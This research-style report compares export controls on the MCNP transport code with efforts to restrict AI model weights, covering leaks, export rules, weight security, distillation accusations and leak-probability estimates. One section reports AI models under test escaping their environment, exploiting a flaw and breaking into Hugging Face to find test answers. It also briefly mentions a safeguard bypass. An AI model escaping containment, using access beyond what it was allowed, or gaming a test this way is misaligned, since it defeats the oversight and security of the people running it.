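Licensed MCNP users get a working program, and they can also ask for the source code, order new releases, take classes at Los Alamos and show a regulator where their software came from. Barred users can get some of this from public websites, and for many jobs they can use a different transport code.

### Source code and new releases

RSICC restricts the source code more than anything else in the package. Applicants who don't explain why they need the source code get only the executable, a restriction that RSICC's *MCNP6.3* attributes to export control regulations. If the applicant is not a US person, the National Nuclear Security Administration must also approve the request, according to RSICC.

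Without the source code, a user can't even fix a bug. It isn't clear whether Iranians lack the source for MCNP5 and MCNPX. They are more likely to lack it for MCNP6, since RSICC has been the main gatekeeper for most of that version's life.

Having only an old executable may matter less than the version lag suggests. Loi, Missaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Photonuclear Neutron Production in OpenMC*, calculated how many neutrons come out of a thin target when gamma rays hit it. They used MCNPX 2.7.0, the version in the grid therapy papers, then repeated all six test cases in MCNP6.2 and got equivalent results, so a user with the older program would have lost nothing on these problems. The cases were deliberately simple, though, with targets so thin that almost every particle collided only once.

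Newer releases can save a lot of time on large models. The faster loading that Los Alamos National Laboratory reported for version 6.4 would save more than two hours each time a fusion engineer opened a model with about 100,000 cells. A medical physicist whose model of a treatment room has a few dozen shapes would hardly notice the difference. Even licensed users can't run MCNP on graphics processors, and the laboratory's *Frequently Asked Questions* rules out adding this for now.

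Bug fixes are harder to replace. RSICC directs users to release notes on Los Alamos's public website, which list the known problems in version 6.3. Someone with an unauthorized copy could read there that a feature gives wrong answers and stop using it, but would need another leak to get the corrected program.

### The nuclear data are free

MCNP reads its data from tables in a format called ACE. Physicists first combine measurements and theory into "evaluated" files, which give their best estimates of the reaction probabilities. Someone then has to process these files into ACE tables for particular temperatures. If the government let everyone have the evaluated files but restricted the ACE tables, barred users would have to do the processing themselves.

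Tatsumi Koi, a physicist at the SLAC laboratory in California, believed that ACE files could not legally go to the countries barred from MCNP, but that the evaluated files were open to everyone (*G4NDL*, undated slides for a CERN working group). He was worried because Geant4, a free simulation toolkit, comes with a similar processed library. He asked whether the group could give data on americium, for example, to an applicant who showed a peaceful purpose. He warned that he was not a lawyer and might be wrong.

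Los Alamos's practice suggests that he was. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2019) was already offering processed libraries for download. Gibson, Saller and colleagues (2025), in *Release of Lib81*, promise the newest one "without restriction". RSICC doesn't include the data with MCNP6.3.1 and tells licensed users to download them from Los Alamos. A government laboratory would be unlikely to publish the files if its own government prohibited it, though its practice isn't a legal ruling.

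The NEA also provides data in this format, and it points out that NJOY, the Los Alamos program that does the processing, is open source. The OpenMC project, which develops a free transport code, offers Los Alamos's libraries converted to its own format.

An Iranian researcher can download the corrected nuclear data tables as easily as an American can, so barred users benefit from the checking as well as the data. Gibson and colleagues found 17 isotopes whose evaluated files contained two inconsistent sets of data on gamma-ray production. The file for ordinary oxygen, which is in both water and concrete, counted some gamma rays twice. The team corrected these problems before processing the files. An earlier library had contained many faulty tables for slow neutrons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Guide for Using ENDF/B-VIII.0 Nuclear Data with MCNP* explains which folder holds the replacements.

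The new library may cause problems in older versions of MCNP, since Gibson and colleagues tested it only with MCNP6.3. In four isotopes, some reactions release more neutrons than older versions were built to handle, but only at energies above 30 MeV, which few users reach. Otherwise, the record doesn't show that barred users are at any disadvantage on data.

### Manuals, classes and help

In November 2001 a US export control office ordered the MCNP manual off all public websites, according to an archived notice from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory has since put the current manual on its own website.

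Classes are a clearer loss, because Los Alamos National Laboratory checks licences and doesn't admit anyone without one, even if their application is pending. A licence for RSICC's cloud server counts, but students who use the server have to wait in a queue for each calculation and can't use the interactive plotter. For a class in March 2026, the laboratory told foreigners from countries listed in Part 810 to allow at least 60 days for security approval. It treats the teaching itself as controlled, and gives MCNP training for foreigners as an example of an activity that falls under Part 810.

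Iranian universities can evidently teach the basics themselves. Their researchers would need the classes most when trying a difficult technique for the first time, such as reliably calculating the radiation behind a very thick shield. A mistake there can produce a wrong number that looks precise.

The developers also answer questions by email. The public *Frequently Asked Questions* covers many of the common ones, such as why MCNP won't start on Windows. An unlicensed user with a less common problem would have to reveal himself to the developers to ask about it. Anyone can ask for help on OpenMC's public forum without a licence.

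### Would a regulator trust the results?

Before a safety regulator relies on a calculation, it needs evidence that the program works for that kind of problem. Loi and colleagues distinguish verification (checking that a program solves its equations correctly) from validation (comparing its answers with the real world). Licensed users receive test problems for both along with MCNP.

Much of the material for validation is public. *GURU* (2026), a paper about using AI agents for engineering, includes an OpenMC model of HTR-10, a small test reactor fuelled with balls of uranium and graphite. The model gave a multiplication factor (k) of 1.01369, against a published benchmark value of 1.01310. This factor is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one, so it is exactly 1 in a steady chain reaction. Anyone with an unauthorized copy of MCNP could make the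 same comparison.

Users of an unauthorized copy would find it harder to show that the copy was genuine and unaltered, and that somebody would tell them about errors. An Iranian company could lose a contract as a result if it wanted a foreign regulator to approve a design. This may not matter within Iran, because Iran's regulator would be judging work on Iranian reactors, and Iranian researchers can check their calculations against those plants' safety reports, as they have done for Bushehr.

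### Codes that need no American licence

A barred user also has the option of giving up on MCNP altogether. Five other codes do much of the same work.

| Code | Developer | Terms | First public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geant4 | International collaboration based at CERN | Open source | 1998 |
| OpenMC | Started at MIT, now has over 100 contributors | Open source | 2012 |
| Serpent | VTT, a Finnish state research institute | Licence required | 2009 |
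| FLUKA | CERN and earlier partners | Licence required | By the 1980s |
| SuperMC | FDS Team, China | Demo version open to everyone | By 2013 |

OpenMC is the most direct replacement for reactor work. Its MIT/X licence lets anyone use, change and share the program, so a user whom RSICC bars from MCNP's source code can still get OpenMC's. Romano (2024), in *Language and design evolution of the OpenMC Monte Carlo particle transport code*, describes an experimental branch that runs on graphics processors, which MCNP can't do. Romano works at Argonne National Laboratory, which like Los Alamos belongs to the Department of Energy, so the department's researchers are helping to develop a free competitor to a program that the department restricts.

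In gamma-ray tests by Loi and colleagues, OpenMC's total neutron yields were within a few tenths of a percent of MCNPX's when both programs used the same data. Changing the data library moved OpenMC's results by up to 13.9%, so the choice of data mattered far more than the choice of program. But they tested an unofficial version of OpenMC. The official version at the time couldn't calculate neutrons produced by gamma rays. The Iranian papers on radiotherapy rooms are about these neutrons, so the official version couldn't replace a fifteen-year-old copy of MCNPX for that work.

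Two codes that agree well on average can also differ in places. *Simulating scintillation detector responses with OpenMC and pyMPPost* (2026) compared OpenMC with MCNPX-PoliMi, an MCNP variant for simulating radiation detectors. The results mostly matched to within a few percent, but OpenMC's were about 40% higher in two narrow ranges of one test.

FLUKA can handle the gamma-ray problem. Its yields differed from OpenMC's by up to about 9% for single-energy gamma rays and about 2.5% for a realistic mixture of energies. Loi and colleagues had no measurements to compare with, and FLUKA uses its own physics models, so they could not tell which code was more accurate.

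An Iranian group used Geant4 instead of MCNP for the treatment room door described earlier. *Neutron spectrometry of (p,n) based neutron fields at the University of Helsinki* (2026) compared Geant4 and MCNP6 with measurements of neutrons from a proton beam. MCNP6 did better at proton energies of 1,960 and 2,040 keV, and Geant4 at 2,310 keV. The two codes disagree more in thick shields. For a planned experiment at the European Spallation Source in Sweden, *Towards high-pressure noble gaseous detectors for coherent elastic neutrino-nucleus scattering* (2026) found that Geant4 predicted visibly fewer neutrons than MCNP beyond about 5 metres of stainless steel.

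Switching to Geant4 also takes work. Geant4 is based on the programming language C++, and users set up problems quite differently than in MCNP, according to *Examining LEGEND-1000 cosmogenic neutron backgrounds in Geant4 and MCNP* (2024). A group with ten years of tested MCNP models would have to rebuild them.

Serpent is popular for reactor physics. *Neutronic Analysis of BEAVRS PWR at Hot Zero Power Condition* (Sadia, Khan and Mollah, 2026) describes a 2014 study in which Finland's nuclear safety authority and VTT tested Serpent together with another Finnish code on a detailed model of a commercial power reactor. But a barred user can't simply download Serpent. RSICC and the NEA Data Bank have distributed it, and both screen the people who order from them.

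### China's SuperMC and Iran's own codes

Iranian researchers have tried SuperMC several times. In the most informative case, *Investigation of the accuracy and precision of the SuperMC3.2.0 advanced software* (Zare Ganjaroodi, Rahgoshay and Sahebi, 2019) modelled the core of the Bushehr power reactor with fresh fuel and the control rods out. SuperMC gave a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 1.01543 and MCNPX 2.6 gave 1.01281, a difference of about 0.26%. The plant's safety report gives 1.018.

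The paper concluded that SuperMC was more accurate because its result was closer to the figure in the safety report. This is weak evidence, because a reactor can't run steadily with a k of 1.018, so the safety report's figure is probably a calculation too. One of the paper's authors also worked for the FDS Team, which makes SuperMC. This suggests that Iranian researchers can get help with SuperMC directly from its developers, which they can't do with MCNP.

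A later Iranian paper, *Simulation and investigation of neutronic parameters of Tehran research reactor core* (2023), called SuperMC simple to use and highly accurate but still made a similar comparison using MCNPX 2.7.0. A restricted program may therefore keep some of its value to barred users as a check on its replacement.

The free version of SuperMC is much less useful. Sadia and colleagues, who work in Bangladesh, found it so hard to build a model from scratch in the demo that they used a ready-made fuel assembly. A run with only 10,000 particles took more than 24 hours, though they blamed this on their limited computing resources.

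Iranians have also written their own transport codes. Gorwitz and colleagues mention one called MCPS-Explicit, which calculates how the neutrons in a reactor change over time. They call it "Iran's own version" of MCNP, but it may share only the Monte Carlo method with MCNP. It can run on simplified data that average reaction probabilities over bands of energy. Two of the early MCNP users, Salehi and Vosoughi, co-wrote a 2021 paper on its method. They had published similar work using MCNPX in 2019, so lack of a copy of the old program was not their reason for writing a new one.

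MCPS-Explicit probably can't match MCNP as a general tool, since Los Alamos has spent decades adding features and testing them. But someone with one particular problem doesn't need a general tool. Gorwitz and colleagues also claim that Iran's ability to modify open-source codes has improved its work on nuclear designs. Their survey doesn't establish what the work was for, but Iran plausibly has that ability, since its physicists can write a transport code.

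### Is a leaky control worth keeping?

The case against the control is that it mostly burdens honest people. Lawful users go through forms and reviews, while Iranian universities use the program anyway. Universities without a copy could have used Geant4 or OpenMC, much as someone refused a restricted AI model can often use open weights. The people best able to get round the control are the ones the US government worries about most. A state weapons programme can pay for a stolen copy or hire physicists to write a replacement, but a hospital physicist in Khartoum probably can't.

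The case for the control is that it can be useful without stopping everyone. It denies barred users classes, fixes and probably the newer source code, and it makes foreign colleagues more hesitant to run calculations for them. It also lets the government watch lawful use. Valentine describes RSICC's record-keeping as a way for the government to monitor how people use American nuclear technology. That monitoring would still be useful if every version of MCNP had leaked, though it doesn't cover users who never applied.

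Leaks and substitutes both weaken the control, and their effects multiply. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of the people it is meant to stop can get an unauthorized copy, and that a substitute would serve 70% of the rest. The control then stops 20% × 30%, or 6%, of the people it targets. If the problem is unusual and a substitute would serve only 20% of the rest, the control stops 16%. Counting leaked copies therefore can't settle the argument. We also need to know how well the substitutes handle the particular calculations that worry the government, and the public comparisons above cover only civil problems.

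RSICC could test part of this by looking for later papers by the people it refused, since it knows who they are and what they wanted to calculate. The refusals achieved little if most of these people soon did the same work with another code, but more if they gave up or took years longer. The 2023 restrictions on SCALE allow a similar test with Chinese and Indian researchers. A drop in their output on problems suited to SCALE, with no matching rise in work using other codes, would suggest that the controls had an effect.

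Both tests would measure the effect only on people who publish, so they would miss a secret programme. Evidence about weapons work would have to come from inside the programme, in something like the files that Israel seized in Tehran. A memo in which a weapons team complained of losing a year to a bug in an old MCNP, or to writing its own replacement, would be strong evidence that the control was worth having. Files showing that the team had used its own code from the start and never missed MCNP would be strong evidence against it.

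## What has happened to AI model weights that their owners tried to restrict?

Meta and the French company Mistral each gave the weights of an AI model to selected outsiders, and both sets of weights soon appeared on the public internet. No company is confirmed to have lost the weights of a top model that it had kept to itself. But the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models' abilities without obtaining the weights.

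### LLaMA

Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. OpenAI and Google only let people send questions to models running on the companies' own computers, but Meta let approved researchers download the weights. Meta decided on each request separately, according to CyberScoop. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* says government officials and members of civil society could also get access.

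Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that someone posted the model's files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests for access. They used a torrent, in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on to others, so Meta could not stop the copying by shutting down a single server. Someone also asked Meta to add the link to its LLaMA page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The leaker was probably an approved researcher or someone who knew one.

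4chan users soon claimed to be running LLaMA at home. This is believable because the smallest version had 7 billion weights, which take up 14 GB at two bytes each. Rounding them to half a byte each cuts this to 3.5 GB, small enough for an ordinary laptop. The NTIA, a US government agency that has studied open weights, notes that a model's size affects how well takedown requests work, because large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A model's owner can't send a request about a copy on a laptop without knowing that the copy exists.

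In response to the leak, Meta said it aimed to share models like LLaMA with researchers who could help evaluate them. In June 2023, senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risks, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model (U.S. Senate, 2023).

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for general download, including commercial use. The leak may have made that decision easier, since keeping the old model restricted no longer achieved much. But Meta had already described LLaMA as a way of "further democratizing access" to AI research, so it might have released Llama 2 this way without a leak.

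### The Mistral model

In late January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. Its answers resembled those of Mistral's models, and VentureBeat reports that users wondered whether the company had leaked it deliberately. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it.

Mistral had made the model in a hurry so that it could start working with a few selected customers. According to a longer version of Mensch's statement that A_A reposted on an internet forum, Mistral started from Llama 2 and finished the main part of the training on the day it released another model, Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B came out on 27 September 2023, and the customers can't have had the finished model before then, so the restriction lasted at most four months, and probably less.

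The leaked copy was "quantised", meaning someone had rounded its weights to make the files smaller. Miqu's 70 billion weights would take up 140 GB at two bytes each, but only 35 GB at half a byte each. Rounding usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but The Decoder reports that Miqu still matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, in most early tests, and that in one it beat everything except GPT-4.

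The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that let Mistral recognise it. Mensch didn't explain how he knew where the leak came from, but he may have used the watermark if each customer's copy had a different one. The watermark didn't stop people from running the model, and Mensch gave no sign in his statement that Mistral would try to get it back. He called it an old model, said the company had distributed it "quite openly", and promised that better ones were coming.

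The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's weights both probably began with someone the company had trusted with a copy, as when an MCNP licensee passes on the program. Neither company made a strong effort to keep its weights secret, so the leaks are a poor guide to what happens to weights that a company tries hard to protect.

### Export law for weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added a control on model weights, under classification number (ECCN) 4E091, to its export regulations as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger rule on AI chips. Companies would have needed permission to send the covered weights abroad, from one foreign country to another, or between parties within a foreign country, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

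The entry covered only closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model processes. Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (10^12) × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Training one with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the threshold.

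Open weights were exempt whatever their size. Closed models weaker than the best open ones were also exempt, even above the threshold, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that models were compared by the amount of computation used to train them. If somebody published an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. This exemption made sense because a foreign buyer who couldn't get the closed model could download the open one. But it also meant that a company in any country could narrow the American control by publishing a large model.

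A developer could determine itself whether its model was exempt, or ask the Commerce Department to decide. The rule covered some weights produced outside the United States and set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad.

Companies never had to comply with most of this. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It also said it would repeal the rule, but took no formal steps to do so for well over a year. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the department should have submitted the announcement to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case, so a later change of policy could expose them to enforcement over transfers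 made in the meantime.

On 12 June 2026, a month after GAO's decision, the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for everybody to comply. It probably couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign because, unlike RSICC, a chat service doesn't normally ask for every user's citizenship.

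The government was apparently concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind. The order restricted access to models that ran on Anthropic's systems and did not require anyone to hand over or delete weights. The department withdrew it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks changes in technology regulation.

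The United States formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The replacement rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It removes the 4E091 control on weights and the related provision on foreign-produced weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). As of late 2026, then, the United States has no standing export control written specifically for advanced model weights. General sanctions and restrictions on military users probably still apply to them, as they do to ordinary software. The government can also restrict a particular model at a few hours' notice without a standing rule, as the June order showed.

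The replacement rule is mostly about chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) presents it as a way to stop foreign companies from avoiding chip limits by renting computing power in other countries. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to Chinese companies. The exporter may also need a licence if the data centre's customer is from another country but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

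Controls on chips can partly substitute for controls on weights, because weights are useless without computers to run them. In July 2026 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a leading model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000 (8%). Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports these leaked remarks and argues from them that limiting chips works better than punishing companies for copying. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a shortage would limit how many people could use a stolen model at once and probably wouldn't stop a government from running it.

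### Protecting weights that never leave the company

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation, is the best-known study of how to prevent the theft of weights. It identifies 38 distinct ways an attacker could try to steal a company's weights. It also estimates how feasible each attack is for different kinds of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded government operations, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

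Defending against so many kinds of attack is hard because a thief needs only one to work. If each of the 38 independently had a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99^38, or about 32%.

The study defines five security levels, each meant to hold off a stronger class of attacker than the last. According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, a company at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and one at level 5 can probably withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable governments. The speaker also says that some researchers still have weights on their own laptops, though companies are moving towards keeping them only in data centres.

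One possible defence is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, because the files are so large. A model with 500 billion weights takes up about 1,000 GB at two bytes per weight. Copying it over the network would take more than 11 days at 1 megabyte per second and almost four months at 100 kilobytes per second, which gives security staff much longer to notice. MCNP5 with all its data could be copied at the slower rate in about six and a half hours. The limit doesn't help against an employee who can walk out with a disk, and it is harder to maintain if customers need to send a lot of data through the same machines.

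Level 5 is still mainly a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is the first version of a detailed standard for bringing data centres up to that level. The standard is meant to let researchers keep working productively, which matters because a company is unlikely to adopt protections that slow it down relative to its competitors. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach Level 5. He expects AI to make weaker attackers more capable, so security that keeps out criminals today may not do so for long.

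A standard also needs someone to enforce it. RAND studied how regulators enforce security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and concluded that enforcement needs capable institutions, clear requirements, compliance checks and penalties. The 2025 export rule would have set some requirements for American weights stored abroad, but the government dropped the whole rule.

Even perfect protection of the weights would not protect what the staff know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to the ideas behind a model, such as a better training method, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Someone may learn a training method from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so limits on how fast files can leave a data centre do not protect it.

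### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

A brief search of the news up to December 2026 found no confirmed theft of weights from a leading AI company. The closest case was in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. The models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

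According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack*, they exploited an unknown flaw in the one service through which the test machines could install software. They then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a computer with internet access. They were looking for the answers to the test, which they had concluded Hugging Face might have. There is no report that they took anyone's weights. OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards.

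The incident is still relevant to theft because a thief who wanted OpenAI's weights might also have to move through its research network and get data out, and the models moved through the network by themselves. But security staff at both companies noticed and stopped the attack, and a few test answers contain far less data than a model.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring. The public found out about LLaMA and Miqu because people posted them where anyone could download them. A government that stole weights would want to keep the theft secret, and a company that noticed might not tell the public, particularly if it was trying to raise money.

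### The distillation accusations

A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. In distillation, it sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The most useful answers include the reasoning steps the stronger model writes before its conclusion, because the new model can learn the method as well as the result. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI's terms of service, for example, generally prohibit.

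OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025, but gave no comparable figures. The table shows the main accusations of 2026.

| When | Accuser | Accused | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | Described as the largest campaign it knew of |
| July | White House | Moonshot | None |
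| September | Anthropic | Seven Chinese companies, including Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges by Moonshot from May to July |
| 30 September | OpenAI | People linked to Moonshot | Related activity across more than 15,000 users |

*Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* (Rowe, 2026) reports the February figures, which average about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could also reach that number, so Anthropic would have needed some other way to identify these accounts.

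Anthropic's September report, summarised in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, contains the most detailed account of how a campaign worked. Anthropic doesn't allow access to Claude from China, and it alleges that Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. When customers put questions to Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, the company allegedly forwarded some of them to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept the answers as training data.

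Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period, according to Anthropic, or about 30,000 a day. The 23 million exchanges from May to July average 250,000 a day. If those ten days were typical and Anthropic counted requests and exchanges the same way, customer requests made up about an eighth of the traffic, and Moonshot presumably generated most of the rest for training.

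Anthropic made similar claims about DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It alleged that SenseTime had bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which would let a company train on Claude's answers without opening an account. The forwarded messages also contained information their authors never meant Anthropic to see, including login details for a Russian government database. If genuine, such details are better evidence of forwarding than the number of accounts, because it is hard to explain how else they would have reached Claude.

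The accused companies have said less than their defenders. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, told the newspaper that the accusation was an attempt to hold back China's progress. He also said that distillation is common throughout the industry, which is true but doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts. China's commerce ministry said that American claims of large-scale distillation had no factual or legal basis, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, an article from the Russian news site The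 Insider.

Independent researchers also doubted the White House's accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable to make Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, while some highlighted the model's own technical innovations. Moonshot could have distilled Fable and still done original work.

A rough calculation suggests why it is hard to tell how much distillation helped Kimi. If each of the 23 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, which is a guess but a reasonable one, Moonshot would have collected 46 billion tokens, equal to about 0.3% of 15 trillion tokens of ordinary training text. So most of Kimi's knowledge can't have come from Claude. But developers use small sets of high-quality examples late in training to teach a model to reason or write code, and 46 billion tokens would be a very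 large set for that purpose. Transformer judged in July that outsiders didn't know how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation, and the later figures don't change that.

It is fairly likely that somebody collected Claude's and GPT's answers on a large scale, since two companies have separately described this in some detail. It is less certain who was responsible. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) covers the campaign that OpenAI described, and even OpenAI attributed only the core of it to people linked to Moonshot. Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse and would benefit if the US government restricted those companies. Neither has published logs that would let outsiders check its claims.

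Anthropic says early evidence shows that its new safeguards cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and that it often bans accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. These figures can include only the collection that Anthropic detects, so the measured amount would also fall if distillers had become better at hiding.

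In October, the news site The Information cited unnamed people who claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because its defences were weaker, and had relied heavily on its answers to train their latest models. None of the three companies had confirmed this when IBTimes UK reported it, and nobody has published technical evidence for it.

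## What does the MCNP record predict for controlled model weights?

If an AI company distributed its weights the way RSICC distributes MCNP, somebody would probably be running them without permission before long. The MCNP record is a weaker guide to what will happen to weights that companies guard, because those companies handle them quite differently. The table compares MCNP with a hypothetical closed model of 1.05 trillion weights at one byte each. That size is realistic, since the research group Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at about a trillion.

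| | MCNP | A closed model of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized copies | Over 24,000 by June 2023 | Perhaps a handful of sites |
| File size | 2.3 GB for MCNP5 with its data | 1,050 GB |
| Hardware to run it | An ordinary computer | One or two servers full of AI chips |
| Do users receive the file? | Yes, except on RSICC's cloud server | No |
| How fast it dates | Versions from about 2011 are still useful | Open weights catch up within months |
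| Substitutes | Several other transport codes | Open weights, which are somewhat weaker |

### The leak arithmetic

Suppose there are n copies and each leaks independently with probability p. The probability that none leaks is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If n is 24,000 for MCNP and we assume p is 1 in 10,000 over the life of each copy, the chance of at least one leak is about 91%. The risk keeps growing because, according to Valentine, RSICC has distributed over 1,000 copies a year for the past decade.

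Now suppose a company keeps its weights at five sites, each with a 2% chance of leaking in a year. That is 200 times the risk assumed for each copy of MCNP, but the chance of at least one leak is only about 10% in one year and 26% in three.

| Copies or sites | Assumed p | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 copies | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 24,000 copies | 1 in 100,000 | 21% |
| Five sites, one year | 2% a year | 10% |
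| Five sites, three years | 2% a year | 26% |
| Five sites, three years | 10% a year | 79% |
| Two sites, three years | 2% a year | 11% |

Every value of p in this table is an assumption. The calculation counts sites instead of individual machines because a thief who gets into a data centre may be able to reach any copy there.

There is little data to replace the assumptions. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar formula to estimate how long a group can keep a secret. He used three scandals: the American PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least half by the time each became public, and from this calculated a yearly exposure rate per person. His estimates range from about 4 in a million for PRISM to 2.45 in 10,000 for the FBI case.

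If 1,000 employees had access to a company's weights for three years, Grimes's rates would imply a 1% to 52% chance of a leak, which is too wide a range to plan with. The rates may also not apply to weights, since someone who tells a reporter about wrongdoing has a different motive from someone who steals a file. Grimes left out exposure by outsiders, so the risk of a break-in would be additional.

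The same rates suggest that MCNP was always likely to leak. The number of copies grew, and Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, explains that the risk then has to be added up as the number changes. A steady rise from zero to 24,000 copies over 13 years would give 156,000 copy-years. Over that many copy-years, the chance of at least one leak is 47% at his lowest rate, and about 38 leaks would be expected at his highest.

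### Why targeted theft breaks the formula

The formula only works if leaks are independent. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, states this assumption and a second one, that earlier events don't change the chance of a leak. Both assumptions are reasonable for careless MCNP users. If a graduate in São Paulo forgets to wipe her laptop, a professor in Lyon doesn't become any more likely to do the same.

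A thief who wants one particular model will look for the weakest of the five sites, and if he fails he can use what he learned to try again. The risk at each site also rises with the model's value, because a more valuable model attracts more skilled thieves.

The sites may also share a weakness. If one flaw would expose the weights at all five, and there is a 2% chance a year that somebody finds it, then the chance of losing the weights this way is 2% a year, while the formula gives about 10%. So the formula can overstate the risk as well as understate it. A powerful government might also decide that it must have the model. If there is a 10% chance of that in a given year, and a 50% chance that the government succeeds if it tries, that adds 5% a year to the risk, and closing three of the five sites might hardly reduce that 5%.

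A company with excellent security can still lose data through a breach at a supplier. In October 2026, breaches at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, exposed the data of several companies. Fireworks discovered a first breach on 6 October. On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines, and a day later they used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The Russian business site Инк names Uber, Notion and Cursor among the companies affected.

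The intruders also got access to some customers' incomplete model weights, according to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, so this may be one of the first known cases of intruders reaching weights that their owners had not shared. The case is minor, though. Fireworks mainly serves open models, so these were probably customized versions of models that anyone can download, and part of a model may be useless without the rest.

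Not all AI companies claim they can stop a targeted attack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a security standard in which Anthropic aimed to protect its weights from criminals, corporate spies and its own employees. The standard covered state-sponsored programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later.

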